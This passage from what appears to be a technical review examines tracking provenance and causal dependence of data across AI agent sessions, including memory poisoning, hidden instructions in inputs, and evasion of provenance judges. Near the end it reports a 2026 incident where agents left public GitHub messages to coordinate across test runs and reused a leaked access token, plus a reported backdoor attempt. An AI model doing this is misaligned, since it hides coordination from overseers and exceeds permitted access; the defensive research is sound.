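risk(c) = 0 if no parent has w(p, c) > τ
```

Suppose a memory has two parents: a web page with risk 3 and weight 0.5, and a statement by the user with risk 0 and weight 0.9. With τ = 0.3, both parents are strong, so the memory gets risk 3. With τ = 0.6, only the user's statement is strong, so the memory counts as trusted.

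For persistence, the same rule can pass on sets of session numbers. A new memory would get the current session's number plus every number in its strong parents' labels.

Ouyang and Hou prove that risk persists along a chain of strong edges. Let m0, m1, ..., mk be a chain of memories in which each is a parent of the next with a weight above τ, and let m0 have risk 2 or 3. Then mk also has risk 2 or 3. The proof takes three steps:

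1. m0 is a strong parent of m1, so its risk is one of the numbers from which the rule takes the highest.
2. The highest number can't be lower than the risk of m0, so m1 has risk 2 or 3. Other parents make no difference, because adding a trusted parent never lowers a maximum.
3. The same argument takes the risk from m1 to m2, and so on to mk.

It works for session labels too, because a union contains every set that goes into it. If m0 has the label {1}, everything at the end of a strong chain from m0 has 1 in its label.

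The theorem assumes that the graph contains every edge in the chain and that every weight is above τ. Neither is certain. By default, MemLineage takes candidate parents from the agent's most recent retrieval. If the agent searches its memory twice and then writes, the results of the first search may still be in its context but missing from the candidates. The judging model receives at most 20 candidates and about the first 2,000 characters of each, so it can't score a sentence near the end of a long entry. The graph also covers only the memory store. In the six-session example, it would contain the sentence that session 3 saved, but not notes.md, release.yml or the template.

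### When the weights fade

Ouyang and Hou tested the threshold with a judge whose scores start at 0.9 and are multiplied by 0.7 at each further hop, so the fifth edge has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. The table shows whether an external source's label reaches the end of the chain.

| Hops | Weight of the last edge | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | kept | kept | kept |
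| 2 | 0.63 | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | 0.44 | kept | kept | lost |
| 5 | 0.22 | kept | lost | lost |

They conclude that five hops require a threshold of at most 0.10, where a test with one hop would have suggested 0.30. They are right that a threshold chosen on short chains can be too high for long ones, but neither number is the actual limit. Any threshold below 0.216 would keep the label over five hops, and 0.10 is the highest value they tested that did. With one hop, 0.50 also worked, and anything below 0.9 would have.

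The decay in scores is an assumption, and Ouyang and Hou did not measure whether it happens. Each weight comes from comparing a memory with its immediate parent, and the fifth summary in a chain may resemble the fourth as closely as the first resembles the original. Scores would fall steadily if each rewrite were looser than the last, or if the judge compared every memory with the original source. A script supplied the scores in these tests, so the results confirm how the rule handles given weights but do not show whether a real judging model would give a true parent 0.9 or 0.2.

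MemLineage's main attack tests use equal weights, leaving the attention method to later work. In these tests, MemLineage blocked all three simulated types of attack, while signatures alone blocked one. This supports storing the union of the labels from one session to the next, but it isn't evidence for or against the more selective methods. The bookkeeping takes about 0.2 milliseconds per write without a judging model.

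The last line of the rule creates another weakness, because MemLineage treats a new memory as trusted if no parent exceeds the threshold. With the threshold τ set to 0.3, MemLineage allowed an unauthorised action when an external parent had a weight of 0.20, but blocked the action when the weight was 0.50. An attacker could exploit this by including text that gets the judging model to give low scores.

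Persistence tracking could fail in the same way without an attacker. If a model draws a little on each of twenty memories and the judge scores each at 0.1, the resulting memory appears to have no parents. Ouyang and Hou offer a strict setting that refuses sensitive actions based on a memory without parents, but it also blocked one of their four legitimate workflows, in which the user had saved an instruction directly. An investigator who only records labels could mark such a memory "unknown", as with the copied template.

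### How accurate the weights can be

Xu and colleagues tested the kinds of evidence that MemLineage would use for its weights. When they asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, whether an output reflected an input, it answered yes for at least 98.5% of pairs, so a judge like this adds almost nothing to the union rule.

Larger models are more discriminating but expensive. The three that supplied the reference answers agreed substantially before discussion (kappa 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Each judgement took about 13 seconds and cost about four cents. Judging twenty memories separately would therefore cost about 80 cents per write and take more than four minutes in sequence. MemLineage's judge scores all the candidates in one call, which should be much cheaper, but its accuracy is unknown.

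Attention has a firmer basis, because in a standard language model only attention moves information between token positions. Xu and colleagues prove that if no chain of attention leads from an input to the output, small changes to the input can't affect the output. But in practice, a model attends at least slightly to everything it reads. Xu and colleagues also prove that neither strong nor weak attention establishes whether the model used an input.

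Their system, Sightline, therefore learns which attention matters. A model has hundreds of attention heads, and each distributes its attention differently over the earlier tokens. Sightline runs a model over a recorded prompt and output, measures how much each head attended to each input, and combines the measurements using weights learned from labelled examples. Averaging the heads in each layer lowered the accuracy score by 6.6 to 13.7 points out of 100. MemLineage's proposed attention weight sums all the heads, so it would probably lose accuracy in the same way.

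Sightline achieved a macro-F1 score of 81 to 87 on the four models tested, compared with 79 to 81 for the best existing method on each model and about 47 for marking every input as used. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to identifying the inputs a model used and identifying those it did not.

Sightline also has a principled way to choose its threshold. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 groups of related examples and picks one input at random from each that is known to have reached the output. The investigator sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest. If the next true case comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most

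```
10 / 1,001  ≈  1%
```

At this setting, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the wrong marks that the union rule would have made. On an agent under attack, with the limit set at 5%, it removed half the label creep and missed 3.9% of true flows. A reading took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. If the model is closed, an open model can read the recorded text instead, with little loss of accuracy on average.

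The limit on misses holds only if new cases resemble the calibration examples, so a team would have to label sessions from its own agent, and those labels would still be judgements. Xu and colleagues also planted unique values, such as names and numbers, in prompts for all four models. In 476 cases the value appeared word for word in the output, which proves a flow from prompt to output without any judge, and Sightline found all 476.

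*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures influence by slightly shifting the numbers that represent a piece of input text and estimating how far the probabilities of the next token move. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant. By this measure, 82 bits flow from the instruction into the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 bits from the employer's hiring criteria.

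This measure weakens when the model is nearly certain, because a small shift then barely changes the probabilities. The model can be this certain about a short decision such as "skip the test". On the most confident fifth of outputs, Xu and colleagues found that GIF ranked a used input above an unused one 63% to 75% of the time, compared with 91% to 96% for Sightline. But each group's comparison favours its own system. Xu and colleagues tested Sightline against their own version of GIF, and Štorek and colleagues had reported that GIF did better than simpler attention methods.

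Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model generate a new one from those messages alone. The new response can safely omit the labels of the excluded messages, although the choice of messages may itself reveal some information. A wrong estimate mainly harms the quality of the response. But the method has to run while the agent is working, so an investigator can't apply it to outputs that later sessions have already used.

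### How NeuroTaint looks for a source

The record that NeuroTaint, the tracker from Cai and colleagues, keeps between sessions is a graph of tool calls and their labels. When the agent reaches a sink, such as writing a report, NeuroTaint collects every source with a recorded path to it. It then applies up to four tests to the text, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. A planted marker. NeuroTaint appends a random string to a source when the agent reads it. If the same string appears at the sink, the text almost certainly came from that source.
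2. Shared wording. It finds the longest sequence that occurs in the same order in both texts and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. A ratio of at least 0.15 counts as a match.
3. Similar meaning. A small model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between the two lists has to reach 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
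4. Similar meaning in part of the source. NeuroTaint splits the source into groups of sentences and compares each with the sink, since one relevant sentence may have little effect on the embedding of a long document.

If none of the four tests finds carry-over, NeuroTaint checks for dependence. It gives a judging model the agent's original history and a copy in which a neutral sentence, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the source. The model judges whether the agent would still have made the same tool call with the altered history, and rates its confidence in that judgment. Cai and colleagues note that this confidence is self-reported and not a calibrated probability.

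The judge predicts what the agent would have done with an altered history instead of rerunning the agent on it. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time. If notes.md and a memory both contain advice to skip a test, the judge may correctly predict that the agent would still have skipped the test if either one alone were replaced. NeuroTaint would then attribute the skipped test to neither source.

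### TaintBench

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from a source is supposed to reach or influence a sink. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and took the majority result.

| Kind of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, shared wording or a matching fragment | 75 | 75 |
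| Reworded content | 85 | 75 |
| Source affects only the decision | 40 | 37 |
| No flow, ordinary cases | 180 | 1 |
| No flow, but source and output share a topic | 14 | 14 |
| No flow, and the model could know the content from training | 6 | 1 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Among the reworded flows, it found 35 of the 42 that passed through several rewrites and 28 of the 30 that crossed between sessions or agents. The examination averaged 0.25 seconds per unit of agent activity, and each call to the judge used about 457 tokens.

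NeuroTaint's overall false-alarm rate was 8%, but the rate depended heavily on the type of scenario. Among scenarios without a flow, it flagged only one of the 180 ordinary ones but all 14 in which the source and the output merely shared a topic. Sessions on the same software project nearly always share a topic, so an investigator there should expect false alarms more often. The mix of related and unrelated sessions would also affect how many of the alarms are correct.

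Cai and colleagues also used a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If those policies covered the scenarios without a flow, a single threshold for all scenarios could have produced more than 16 false alarms.

The labels come from the design of each scenario, not from measuring what influenced the agent. Two of the researchers reviewed all the scenario templates and representative runs, but a scenario keeps its label even if the agent doesn't behave as planned. NeuroTaint's recall fell to 55% when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model refused some of the actions, so some of the flows counted as missed probably never took place.

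They also ran their own version of FIDES, the rival system, which found 108 flows, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. It raised no alarms, true or false, on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses. The cause may be how FIDES was connected to those frameworks rather than how it tracks data. FIDES is also designed to enforce rules while an agent runs, not to explain afterwards which source affected which action, so the comparison doesn't fairly measure how well it does its own task.

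### Similarity in the six-session example

Suppose the note from session 1 reads "The integration test is flaky, so later runs should skip it". Session 6, in its unrelated workspace, writes "The login test is flaky". Session 4 publishes the release and reports "Version 2.3 published successfully". Counting whole words, the test for shared wording gives:

```
session 6:  "the", "test", "is", "flaky"  =  4 of 5 words  =  0.80
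session 4:  no shared words               =  0 of 4 words  =  0
```

With a threshold of 0.15, comparing wording alone marks the unrelated session and misses the dependent one. Comparing embeddings would probably lead to the same two mistakes, because the unrelated session's remark about a flaky login test is close in meaning to the note, while the dependent session's routine release message is not.

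NeuroTaint's graph would protect session 6 because no recorded path leads there from session 1. If every session reads the same notes, that protection disappears and the decision depends only on the text tests, which flagged all 14 scenarios with a shared topic.

A model can also call a test flaky because it learned in training that tests sometimes are. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) examined questions that models could answer either from training or from a passage in the context. According to its classifier, the models used the passage in 87.1% of cases, so if a session has read the note and repeats its claim, the note is a likely source. But the classifiers became less accurate when the right answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, which is close to the situation in session 6.

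In session 4, the path breaks at the script, as it would in any record that contains only tool calls. Even if that link were restored, the text tests would find nothing in common between the note and the release message. The judge might still find the connection, but NeuroTaint runs it only when the agent calls a sink, and the agent makes no call when it leaves a test report unopened. An investigator could treat publishing the release as the sink and ask whether the agent would have published it without the memory, but this works only if someone chose the right sink beforehand.

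### What remains after several hops

A tracker that works hop by hop, as MemLineage does, has to recognise every link in a chain. If it recognises each one with probability r and its misses are independent, it recovers a whole chain of k hops with probability rᵏ. NeuroTaint's recall on reworded content was 75 of 85, or about 0.88. If a tracker had this recall at each hop, five hops would give

```
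0.88⁵  ≈  0.53
```

| Recall per hop | 1 hop | 3 hops | 5 hops | 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The figure of 0.53 is illustrative, not a result for NeuroTaint, whose recall applies to whole scenarios, some of which already contain several rewrites. Assuming that misses are independent may also be too pessimistic. If the tracker mostly misses certain kinds of text, its misses will be concentrated in a few chains, and more chains will survive intact. Data can also reach the same place by more than one route. With two separate five-hop routes, the chance of recovering at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.53)², or about 0.78.

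NeuroTaint avoids multiplying errors in this way by comparing the original source directly with the final output. But direct comparison becomes harder as each session rewords the last. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) measured this loss within long conversations between users, agents and tools. They call it provenance collapse. When an agent has already restated a source, the model attends to the restatement and only a little to the original. Direct attribution gave any score to fewer than 20% of the true sources two steps back.

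Tokengeist starts from a phrase in the final answer and finds the three earlier messages that influenced it most. It then repeats the search for each message the agent wrote, and follows each tool result back to the call that produced it. In customer-service conversations whose longest chains averaged 6.9 steps, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two ways of measuring attention.

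If each source had only one route of about seven steps and misses were independent, finding 87% of the sources would require 98% recall at every step. Tokengeist's individual links were much less accurate, with an F1 score, which combines missed and false links, of between 40 and 63 out of 100 on the same conversations for the two models in the main results. It can still reach the right source because it follows several candidates at once, so a missed link on one route doesn't always matter. When Tang and colleagues used only embedding similarity to choose the links, Tokengeist still found 76.5% of the sources, but the F1 score for links was 14.7. An investigator could trust such a trace more as a list of possible origins than as an account of how the data travelled.

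Language models produced the reference chains, and three of the researchers checked a sample of them. The test also covers only single conversations, in which every message is in the record, whereas the script's copy in the six-session example is not.

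## Testing dependence by removing earlier data

To test whether session 1's note led session 4 to leave the test report unopened, an investigator can rerun session 4 without the earlier data and see whether it opens the report. Comparing texts can't show whether the note had that effect.

### Dependence as a difference in probability

The philosopher David Lewis proposed that an event causally depends on an earlier one if it would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example in which this definition is too strict. A bomb explodes if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes, and someone turns a dial that makes the explosion much more likely. If the bomb goes off, turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. Lewis's later definition requires only that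 the event's chance would have been much lower without the earlier one.

Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so agents need the later definition:

```
dependence = P(decision, with session 1's writes) − P(decision, without them)
```

If session 4 leaves the report unopened in 90% of runs when session 1's writes are kept and in 10% when they are removed, the dependence is 80 percentage points. "Much lower" sets no threshold, so the investigator has to decide how large a difference matters.

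The test must also define what "without them" means. Deleting a note shortens the context and moves the text after it, which alone may change the model's behaviour. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *MemCredit* that their tests of individual memories include such effects. Replacing the note with irrelevant text of the same length avoids most of the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) call this a placebo history in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Their other options are to correct the error, insert an error into a clean history, or attribute the same words to a different source. They cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which moving an identical false claim between the model's own reasoning and other sources changed the model's correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

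### Removing one input or replaying the chain

An investigator can leave everything else in place and delete only the memory entry that session 4 received. This measures a direct effect. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to go back to session 1, remove the note and rerun everything that followed. The two tests can disagree:

| Change | What session 4 then finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
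| Delete notes.md just before session 4 | The memory entry is still there | The report stays unopened |
| Delete the memory entry just before session 4 | release.yml and the template still leave out the test | Depends on whether session 4 looks at those files |
| Remove the note and rerun sessions 2 to 4 and the script | The release steps include the test | Session 4 opens the report |

If session 4 concludes from release.yml that the project doesn't use integration tests, deleting the memory entry doesn't change that conclusion, even though the whole chain depends on session 1. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that combining a corrected history with an environment the error has already changed can create a situation that would never have arisen.

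The disagreement can also go the other way. In a variant of the example, session 4 leaves the report unopened in 90% of runs with the memory entry and 10% without it. Session 3 writes that entry in 90% of runs with session 1's note and 60% without it, because session 2 often drops the test for reasons unrelated to the note.

```
deleting the entry:   0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80
replaying the chain:  (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10) − (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10)
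                      = 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24
```

Session 4 depends heavily on the entry but much less on session 1. Only the replay measures persistence from session 1.

### The effect of rerunning

A replay gives every later step a new random draw, which can itself change the outcome. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial chain. A retrieval returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a later tool call copies that value in 90% of runs and reverses it in 10%. The outcome is the average of the two values. A step before the retrieval has no connection to the outcome.

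Suppose both values were 1, so the outcome was 1. Redrawing the retrieval and everything after it lowers the outcome from 1 to an average of 0.5. Redrawing the unconnected step and everything after it has the same effect, because the retrieval is redrawn too. The unconnected step therefore appears to matter as much as the retrieval, even though it is irrelevant to the outcome.

Reusing the original run's random numbers gives the irrelevant step an effect of exactly zero, but it sometimes gives the retrieval an effect of zero too. In the 10% of runs where the tool call reverses the value, the outcome is the average of a 0 and a 1 whatever the retrieval returned. If Mahale holds the tool call fixed in those runs, the retrieval has an effect of 0.25. An effect of zero in one replayed run therefore doesn't prove that a step did nothing.

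A control group also solves the problem. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for testing explanations of agent failures, reruns the agent from the same point five times with a proposed correction and five times with its original action. In Mahale's chain, a control that kept the unconnected step's original value would also average 0.5, so the two groups would not differ. A control that kept the retrieval's value of 1 would average 0.95, a difference of 0.45. To test session 1's note, an investigator should therefore compare replays of the later sessions without the note to replays with it, not to the original log.

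*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses the same problem by looking for the step at which the outcome was settled. This rule selected the tool call in all 60 runs of Mahale's chain, while the method with fixed random numbers selected the retrieval in 52. An investigator tracing a wrong decision to its origin needs to find the retrieval.

### Two notes that each suffice

Session 2 might find two pieces of advice to skip the integration test, one in session 1's note and one in an older team guideline. If either is enough, removing one changes nothing:

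| | Guideline present | Guideline removed |
|---|---|---|
| Note present | Test left out | Test left out |
| Note removed | Test left out | Test kept |

Halpern (2015) discusses a similar puzzle in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw. However, Halpern's definition lets us hold other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

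An agent may base a decision on an earlier note and stop searching before it opens a guideline that supports the same decision. If the note is deleted, the agent searches further, finds the guideline and decides the same way, so the rerun shows no dependence on the note. A rerun that also blocks the guideline, which the agent never read in the original run, shows that the note caused the decision.

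Removing one piece of earlier data doesn't reveal dependence if the agent read two before deciding and either would have been enough for the same decision. A corresponding example in the literature is a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to start. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) explains that under Halpern's modified definition, neither is a cause alone but the two together are. Under the earlier definition in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), each is a cause, because the fire depends on the lightning if there is no match. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them.

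An investigator can report the results for all four combinations without settling the dispute. If both pieces of advice came from session 1, removing all of that session's writes at once would reveal the dependence. If they came from different sessions, the decision depends on the two sessions jointly but on neither alone.

The number of combinations doubles with each added memory, so twenty memories have 2²⁰, or about a million. *Causal Agent Replay* samples combinations of steps to estimate Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each item over every possible order. Shapley values would give each of the two notes half the credit.

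Guo and colleagues test each memory alongside different subsets of the others, so a duplicate is less likely to hide that memory's effect. In 1,041 such tests on 45 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, 86.9% produced no measurable change in behaviour. A memory's similarity to the current situation had almost no correlation with its effect (−0.011). *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes single documents from an agent's search results and reruns the steps that follow. It also found that a document's apparent usefulness did not predict its causal usefulness. An investigator who tested only the memories most similar to the later task could therefore miss memories that affected the agent's behaviour.

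### Decisions made anyway, and missing files

A session may read the note and skip a test that it would have skipped anyway. Its decision then does not depend on the note, even if its output repeats the note's wording, which is carry-over.

The result is harder to interpret when removing the note changes the agent's behavior in only some runs. If the agent skips the test in 60% of runs without the note and 90% with it, the dependence is 30 percentage points. Reruns can't show whether the logged session would have skipped the test anyway, but they can help estimate the odds. If the note never causes a run to keep a test it would otherwise have skipped, it accounts for 30 of every 90 runs that skip the test, so there is a one in three chance that the logged session skipped the test because of the note.

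A session can also influence later ones by deleting data. Suppose session 1 deletes a checklist that includes an instruction to open every failing test report. Session 4 then never reads the checklist, and deleting session 1's files would not bring it back. Lewis extended his theory of causation to absences like this, so that a gardener's failure to water plants can cause their death. Removing session 1's writes therefore has to include undoing its deletions. The safest starting point is a copy of the workspace from just before session 1.

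### How many reruns are enough

Suppose session 4 leaves the report unopened in 10% of runs without session 1's writes and in 20% with them. An investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The standard approximation for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs in each group:

```
n = [ 1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ]²
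    ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)²   ≈   199
```

The figure 0.15 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen error rates. Small differences are much more expensive to detect:

| Rate without the writes | Rate with the writes | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 686 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 10% | 50% | 20 |

Testing whether one later decision depends on one earlier session takes two groups of 199 runs, or 398 in total. Each run replays sessions 2, 3 and 4, which makes 1,194 sessions. Testing all 55,945 pairs of sessions on the *Agents of Chaos* dashboard would take at least 22 million runs. Testing session 1 against each of the 334 later sessions would produce about 17 false positives on average if none of them depended on it. A provenance graph can reduce the number of tests by ruling out pairs with no path between them.

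With five runs per group, as in ReplayRCA, a single comparison can detect only very large differences. A result of 0 in 5 against 4 in 5 is just significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, but 0 in 5 against 3 in 5 is not.

### Running the agent or predicting what it would do

Asking a language model what the agent would have done without the earlier data takes much less computation than rerunning the agent, and NeuroTaint's judge works this way. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that one cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it by reading a finished log. They would accept a prediction only if the method's developers had checked it against real interventions and reported its accuracy.

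Real reruns can also go wrong if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and restored them with a fixed program in place of a language model. Tools in the environment failed at random. At a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and at 20%, 20 did, because the saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Five restored copies of each state agreed with each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the fault. Restoring the position made all 24 runs match the original.

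The final scores were the same in every case, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences change the behaviour of an agent that runs on a language model. They advise replaying some unedited runs first and measuring how well the replays match the originals. ReplayRCA similarly checks that its replay reproduces every recorded observation byte for byte before it changes anything. With hosted models, an exact replay may be impossible even with the right files, so investigators have to compare rates over many runs.

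### Whether a log can separate a bad memory from a bad model

Ahad and colleagues, who tested how long FIDES keeps its labels, argue that session logs can't show whether a misleading memory or a misaligned model caused a violation. A misaligned model is one whose training has given it unwanted tendencies. The violation is again a report that includes a forbidden identifier, such as a customer number. The argument has four premises:

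1. Two systems can break the rule equally often. In one, an ordinary model follows a false policy from its memory. In the other, the memory is clean, but training has made the model include the identifier.
2. A harmless document can take the false policy's place in the clean memory without changing what the agents retrieve.
3. The false policy reads like a real one and passes every safety filter, so nothing in the logs distinguishes it from the harmless document.
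4. Retraining changes which outputs a model gives for its inputs, and cannot show whether an output came from the memory or from the model's weights.

Ahad and colleagues conclude that someone auditing the model would see no difference between the two systems and would retrain the model, leaving the false policy in place.

Two such systems could plausibly exist, but the third premise conflicts with the paper's own definition of a log, which includes the retrieved documents. Only one of the logs would contain the policy that agents should include customer numbers. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent cited that policy in its recorded reasoning. The second premise also needs more support, because the proof gives the replacement document an embedding of the same length, but a search by meaning also depends on the embedding's direction. An auditor could also distinguish the two models by running each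 with an empty memory, which would stop the violations only in the ordinary one.

The log alone cannot show that the false policy caused the violation. A misaligned model could retrieve the policy, ignore it and produce the same output for unrelated reasons, leaving an identical log. Only a run without the policy could distinguish the two cases.

Ahad and colleagues also applied three existing log-based methods for attributing failures to 64 cases in which the false policy had caused violations. One method, which they call "log-counterfactual", attributed all 64 cases to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and a third classified every case as ambiguous. The paper's summary mentions only the log-counterfactual result.

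Those 64 cases came from a set of 70 documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. The language model gpt-oss-20b wrote some of them from public regulations, company filings and a corporate handbook, and the researchers wrote others. The test included no misaligned models, so a method that always identified the memory as the cause would have scored 100%. The test shows that these methods can fail badly on false policies, but it doesn't measure how well any method distinguishes between the two causes.

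### Finding the responsible memory by removal

Ahad and colleagues propose a removal test that they call counterfactual composition testing:

1. Run the agents three times with the full memory. If most runs show no violation, stop.
2. Remove the most frequently retrieved entry and run the agents three more times.
3. If most of these runs show no violation, name that entry as the cause. Otherwise, put it back and try the next one.

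The method was tested on 25 scenarios with a planted document and 14 without one. It identified the planted document in 21 of the 25. In one of the other four, the violation did not recur, and leaving that case out gives the reported 87.5%, or 21 of 24. It raised no false alarms in the 14 harmless scenarios.

These samples are small. The 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 97% for 21 of 24, and 0% to 23% for 0 of 14. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the attack scenarios reused eight documents across three models. Ahad and colleagues also ran the experiment six times, changing the number of trials or the documents along the way, before it met all their criteria. Two of the earlier versions each had a false alarm.

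The false-alarm figure is a poor measure of the risk of identifying the wrong entry as the cause, because the procedure stops at once if it finds no violation. If a violation occurs in 90% of runs, removing an irrelevant entry would still leave at least two of three runs without a violation 2.8% of the time. With twenty irrelevant entries to try before the right one, the probability of wrongly identifying one of them would be 1 − 0.972²⁰, or about 43%. Trying frequently retrieved entries first reduces this risk when, as here, the planted document was designed to come up in many searches.

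In the three remaining misses, gpt-oss-20b kept producing patient identifiers after the document was removed. Ahad and colleagues again attribute this to text that had accumulated in memory. Removing one entry does not remove later text derived from it, so a replay from a clean memory would be a better test. The procedure also removes entries one at a time, so it would miss dependence on two notes when either alone is enough to produce the output.

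### Restoring the description but keeping the memories

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether an agent returns to its old behaviour after only the visible change is undone. Tallam edited the agent's self-description from careful to decisive, let it store memories, then restored the original description but kept the memories. A judging model rated how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the edited description and the memories, and 5.4 with the original description restored and the memories kept.

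```
(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68
```

About two thirds of the change therefore remained. But the stored conversations included users asking for quick answers with few caveats. An agent that had kept its original description might have stored and followed the same requests, and Tallam did not test this.

In a larger pilot with two models and 240 responses, Tallam replaced the judge with a measure of how far each response's embedding was from that of the original agent:

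| Condition | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited description | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited description and memories | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

On average, restoring the description left nearly 80% of the combined change for both models. But the memories were 50 general technical questions and answers that Tallam supplied, not notes by the agent. The remaining change could come from the memories' content, from having any extra text in the context, or from random variation between responses.

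The pilot did not test an agent with its description restored and its memories cleared, which would receive exactly the same input as the original. It compared the original responses only with themselves, so their distance was zero by definition and did not measure random variation. If the restored and cleared agent's responses differed from the original's by about 0.15, random variation could explain the pilot's result. If they were nearly identical, the pilot's result would have to come from having the memories in the context. Tallam plans to add this condition and another with irrelevant text of the same length as the memories, which would separate the effect of the memories' content from that of a longer context.

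### Using the graph for repair

An investigator who has found a harmful source can use the provenance graph to remove its effects. Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, describes a system that records the parents of every stored memory and summary. Once someone identifies a suspicious source, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It follows the graph forward and revokes every stored item that descends from the source.
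2. It reruns only the steps that wrote those items, using inputs from which it has removed or replaced the revoked material.
3. If it can't clean the inputs safely, it returns to an earlier checkpoint and reruns everything after it.

In one test, an agent read a malicious file containing an instruction to consult a restricted document about travel expenses. It saved that instruction, along with a correct fact about a contractor's meal allowance. The system revoked four items and reran two writing steps. The agent then used the public travel policy and still had the fact about the allowance.

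Uyar compared several ways to recover from such attacks across eight task chains, using a fixed program in place of a language model. For individual memories that the agent retrieved by search, the results were:

| Recovery method | Attack still works | Useful memories kept | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 0% | 8 |
| Deletion without replay | no | 0% | 8 |
| Full rollback and replay | no | 75% | 17 |
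| Selective revocation and replay | no | 75% | 9 |

The follow-up tasks needed eight calls even without recovery, so selective replay added one call and full rollback added nine. For running summaries, the system always had to fall back on full rollback, so it saved no calls. With a real model, qwen2.5:14b, the attack persisted in all six runs without recovery and in none of the six with selective replay. Those runs covered only two task chains.

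In the six-session example, the same approach would mark both the readme.md that session 5 corrected and the files and memory that led to session 4. Replaying session 5 without the note should produce the same corrected file, which would suggest that the file did not depend on session 1. Uyar's system would have to cover ordinary files and the script's copying before it could do this.

Uyar proves that the repaired state is independent of the harmful source under four assumptions: all influence passes through recorded items, the graph is complete, every harmful source is among the suspected ones, and replay always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often don't meet the last assumption, so a replay produces one possible clean state, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the attack. The repair also covers only stored data. If session 4 has already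 published a release without its integration test, rebuilding the agent's memory will not withdraw that release.

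## Routes that leave no record

When the provenance graph contains no path from session 1 to a later session, an investigator may conclude that nothing from session 1 persisted there and skip the expensive reruns. This reasoning has two steps:

```
session 1 affected session B
    =>  some real route led from session 1 to B
    =>  the graph contains a path from session 1 to B
```

The first step holds if "route" includes people and missing files as well as copied text. The second step holds only if the log covers every route, assigns each read and write to the right session, and has not lost or changed any entries. All three conditions failed in incidents in 2026.

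### A message board outside the monitored machines

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, virtual machines isolated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the agents had internet access by design. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and agents in other runs found and used them.

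One of these messages was a README file, the introductory text that GitHub displays with a project. According to *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), the README's author asked other agents not to use up the account's shared quota of requests, to wait before overwriting a shared task file, and to post any solutions where "future" agents could find them. The law firm Steptoe quotes AISI's technical report as calling the project a shared "message board".

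The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that agents in three other runs found the account's access token in a public post and used it. The first agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of the three ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the notes passed between models from different companies.

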